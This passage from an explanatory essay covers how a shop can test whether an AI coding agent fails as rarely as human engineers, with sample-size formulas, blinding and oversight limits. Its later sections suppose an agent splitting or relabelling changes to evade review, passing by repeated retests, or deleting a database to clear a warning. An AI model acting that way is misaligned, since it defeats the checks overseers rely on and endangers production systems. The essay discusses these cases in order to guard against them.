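Agents can also make rollback harder. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on reliability by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, warns that returning to the last good version becomes risky when dozens of changes have followed the faulty one, because it may also remove bug fixes and security patches. A company that deploys 3,000 changes a month makes about 300 in three days. The paper recommends quick, targeted fixes and switches that turn off only the faulty code. But paddo notes that a switch helps only if someone built it in beforehand.

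### How many changes a comparison needs

To apply the bar, the shop has to measure failure rates, and small samples can mislead it. Suppose 20 of the engineers' last 500 changes failed (4%), compared with 30 of the agent's last 500 (6%). These samples are too small to show whether the agent has reached parity. A standard test finds no significant difference, which the shop could mistake for parity, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 percentage points in the agent's favour to 4.7 points against it.

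The number of changes it would need in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.842 sets an 80% chance of finding a real one. To tell a 5% failure rate from a 6% one, the shop needs about 8,200 changes by engineers and 8,200 by the agent. Telling 5% from 2.5% takes about 900 of each, because larger differences are easier to detect.

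For parity, a non-inferiority test is more suitable. It asks whether the agent is worse than the engineers by no more than a margin that the shop fixes in advance. The test starts from the assumption that the agent is too much worse, and the data have to rule that out, so a small sample can't produce a pass just by being unclear. For a margin of one percentage point and a human failure rate of 5%, the number per group is:

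n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,900

With 1.645 in the formula, an agent that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing. If 295 of the engineers' 5,900 changes fail (5.0%) and 313 of the agent's do (5.3%), the upper limit for the difference is just under one percentage point, so the agent passes. With 0.842, an agent truly as good as the engineers has an 80% chance of passing. An agent with a true failure rate of 5.5% passes about a third of the time.

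The margin matters as much as the test. At 3,000 changes a month, even a one-point margin could mean 30 more failures. With a three-point margin, the shop would need only about 650 changes per group, but an agent that failed 7% of the time would often pass. To enforce a stricter standard, the shop would require the data to show that the agent's failure rate is lower than the human rate by at least the margin.

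If the shop's engineers make 1,000 changes a month, they need six months to make 5,900. If the agent makes three changes for each one by an engineer, about 3,900 engineers' changes are enough, which takes four months. All these numbers assume that failures are independent. If the outcomes of changes in the same month have a correlation of only 0.001, and the engineers and the agent each make 1,000 changes a month, the shop needs about twice as many changes. A small company may never have enough and would have to pool its results with those of other customers of the same agent.

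The rate of severe failures is even harder to check. By the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, the agent has to make 30,000 changes without a severe failure before the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. That takes ten months at 3,000 changes a month, and a rate of 0.01% would still mean a severe failure about every three months. One severe failure during the count would raise the number of changes needed to about 47,000. Checking the 0.001% limit in the shop's graded bar would take 300,000 changes without a severe failure, or more than eight years.

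The shop can learn more by using a copy of its system to rehearse dangerous situations, such as one where the agent could clear a warning by deleting the database. If the agent avoids the mistake in all 300 rehearsals, the shop can be 95% confident that it makes such mistakes less than 1% of the time in these situations. If only one real change in 1,000 presents a situation like this, the rate of these mistakes across all changes is below 0.001%. The calculation works only if the rehearsals resemble the real situations and the agent behaves the same way in both. These are strong assumptions, so the third kind of change also needs limits on what the agent can do.

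Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe such limits for Google's agents that respond to outages. The agents' tools must show what an action would do before it happens, and must be unable to take down the live service on their own, whoever calls them. An agent starts by proposing actions for a person to approve. It can act alone on a particular kind of incident only after its answers have consistently matched expert-verified ones over a sustained period. If the risk looks unusually high at the time, the system still requires a person's approval.

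### Matching the tasks and hiding the author

Even a large sample misleads if the agent and the engineers do different work. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which can stop other code from working, in 6.72% of agents' pull requests that reorganised code and 9.35% of those that did routine chores. Both rates were substantially higher than the rate for work that added something new.

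The agent and the engineers could both fail on 3% of new features and 9% of maintenance tasks and still have different overall failure rates. If 80% of the agent's tasks are new features and the rest are maintenance, its overall failure rate is 4.2%, while engineers with the reverse mix have a rate of 7.8%.

The best solution is to sort incoming tasks by type and, within each type, assign them at random to the agent or an engineer. Where that would be too dangerous, the agent can draft a change that nobody deploys while an engineer does the task, and the team can compare the two results. The team shouldn't let the agent choose tasks based on its confidence. In the same study, 3% to 4% of changes were potentially breaking even when agents expressed high confidence (8 to 10).

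An assessor then has to decide which failures count and which change caused each one. The assessor should not know who made each change, because reviewers say they demand more evidence from AI. A colleague can first remove the author's name, any marks left by the agent and the description of the change. Assessors may still recognize the author by style, so they should also guess who wrote each change. If half the changes are the agent's and the assessors guess right much more than half the time, they weren't really blind. Two people should independently assess at least a sample of the failures, to show how much the count depends on the assessor.

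*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks for some of the same information. A report should give how much human graders agreed, the uncertainty in the results and the number of test runs. If it has a human baseline, it should explain how the people's test differed from the AI system's and how the developers elicited the people's performance. For the shop, this would mean saying whether the engineers knew they were in a trial, since knowing may have made them more careful than usual. If a human baseline isn't feasible, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

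Under the standard, developers should also report what results would prove a conclusion wrong and whether they registered this in advance. A shop that fixes its margin and sample size before the trial does much the same. But the standard covers only reporting, so a company could comply by fully describing a poor baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they gave many details inconsistently, while a few appeared in none of the reports. The shop may therefore have to ask its agent's developer for the missing details.

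### When the model changes

A model may well be replaced before a six-month trial of it ends. The new version can fix old faults and introduce others, so the old version's record is weaker evidence of how it will perform. The shop could give older evidence less weight, for example by counting ten changes by the old version as one by the new. Then 30,000 changes without a severe failure would count as 3,000, and the upper limit on the severe failure rate would rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. There is no agreed way to choose that weight, but ignoring the change of version gives the old evidence full weight.

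An agent can also change without a new model. By paddo's account, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes: it had reduced the agent's reasoning to make it faster, introduced a bug that discarded some of its earlier thinking, and instructed it to write less. Anthropic's evaluations before the release of the last change had found no regressions. After the complaints, it promised broader evaluations and gradual releases for such changes. The shop should therefore record the agent's settings and instructions as well as the model's version, and treat a change to any of them as a reason to check the agent again.

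*Assay* (2026), a proposed system for keeping evidence about AI-assisted changes, marks a claim as stale when the code behind it changes, and nobody can accept the claim until someone confirms it again. Meta's 60-day window similarly limits the evidence for runbooks to recent results.

The shop can shorten a new trial by giving the old and new versions the same stored tasks. Suppose the old version fails on 5% of tasks and the new one on 6%, but they mostly fail on the same ones, so their results differ on only 3% of tasks. About 2,300 tasks are then enough to detect the difference, compared with 8,200 per version if each had different tasks. But stored tasks test only for faults that someone has thought to check for, as Anthropic's case suggests. Even after passing, the new version should start with smaller releases and closer review than its predecessor had.

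### Splitting and relabelling changes

People or agents can meet a graded bar without becoming any safer. For example, an agent that splits its tasks into more changes lowers its failure rate per change. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) suggests that teams might review only pull requests above some level of complexity, such as a number of files or changed lines. An agent could stay below any such limit, and so avoid review, by sending smaller pieces.

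Even small changes can be dangerous. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model that predicts which code changes at Amazon's Prime Video will cause incidents. About 5% of changes do. Adding the number of changed lines as an input made the model's predictions worse. The model caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. If those figures hold when 5% of changes are risky, about 1.1% of the changes it doesn't flag would still cause incidents.

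The shop shouldn't forbid splitting, because small releases are easier to test and roll back. It only needs to make sure that splitting doesn't help an agent pass. Counting failures per task does this, and so does an error budget, since a fault causes the same number of failed requests however many parts the change came in. A risk score can even make splitting a disadvantage. *Assay* scores each part of a program like this:

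risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the past 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, number of other parts that depend on it ÷ 10)

If the shop's payment code had 12 commits in that time and 15 other parts depend on it, the score is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. One more commit would barely change the score, but ten more would raise it to the maximum of 1. At higher levels of risk and reach, *Assay* requires more tests, then a scan for leaked passwords, and finally a person's approval.

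Relabelling is easier to prevent if the shop grades a change by what it can affect, not by its description. An agent may call its work "tidying up", but a program can check whether the change touches payment code or access rights. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes a score for network changes that rises with their reach, novelty and the share of affected behaviour that tests don't cover. The last factor would help with the double charge if the shop measured which situations had been tested and not just which lines of code had run, because the tests may have run every line of the new code without ever trying a late response from the bank.

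Rules based on names are weaker because someone could get around them by choosing another name. For example, Meta excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, though RADAR's other checks would still apply to a runbook that avoided this rule.

A stricter bar for agents also gives people a reason to hide that they used one. An engineer could submit the agent's work under their own name and face the lower standard. Gentoo's ban has the same weakness, because it depends on contributors being honest. Under the Linux kernel's rule, there is less to gain from hiding the agent, since the person who submits the code is responsible for it either way. At Meta, engineers may instead have a reason to present their own changes as coming from an approved runbook, because those changes have a looser limit. If the shop sets the same checks for the same kind of change, whoever made it, nobody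 gains by misstating the author, and the shop can still record the author to compare failure rates.

Retesting an agent until it passes is a subtler way to get around the bar. An agent that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing one non-inferiority test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The shop should therefore decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and report any failures.

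A random audit can show how often labels are wrong. If 5% of the changes labeled easily reversed are mislabeled, a check of 100 of them will almost certainly find at least one error. If only 1% are, it will find at least one about 63% of the time. An audit that finds no errors is therefore not enough reason to let an agent delete data on its own. To prevent that, the shop should rely on the agent's permissions, which stay the same whatever label a change has.
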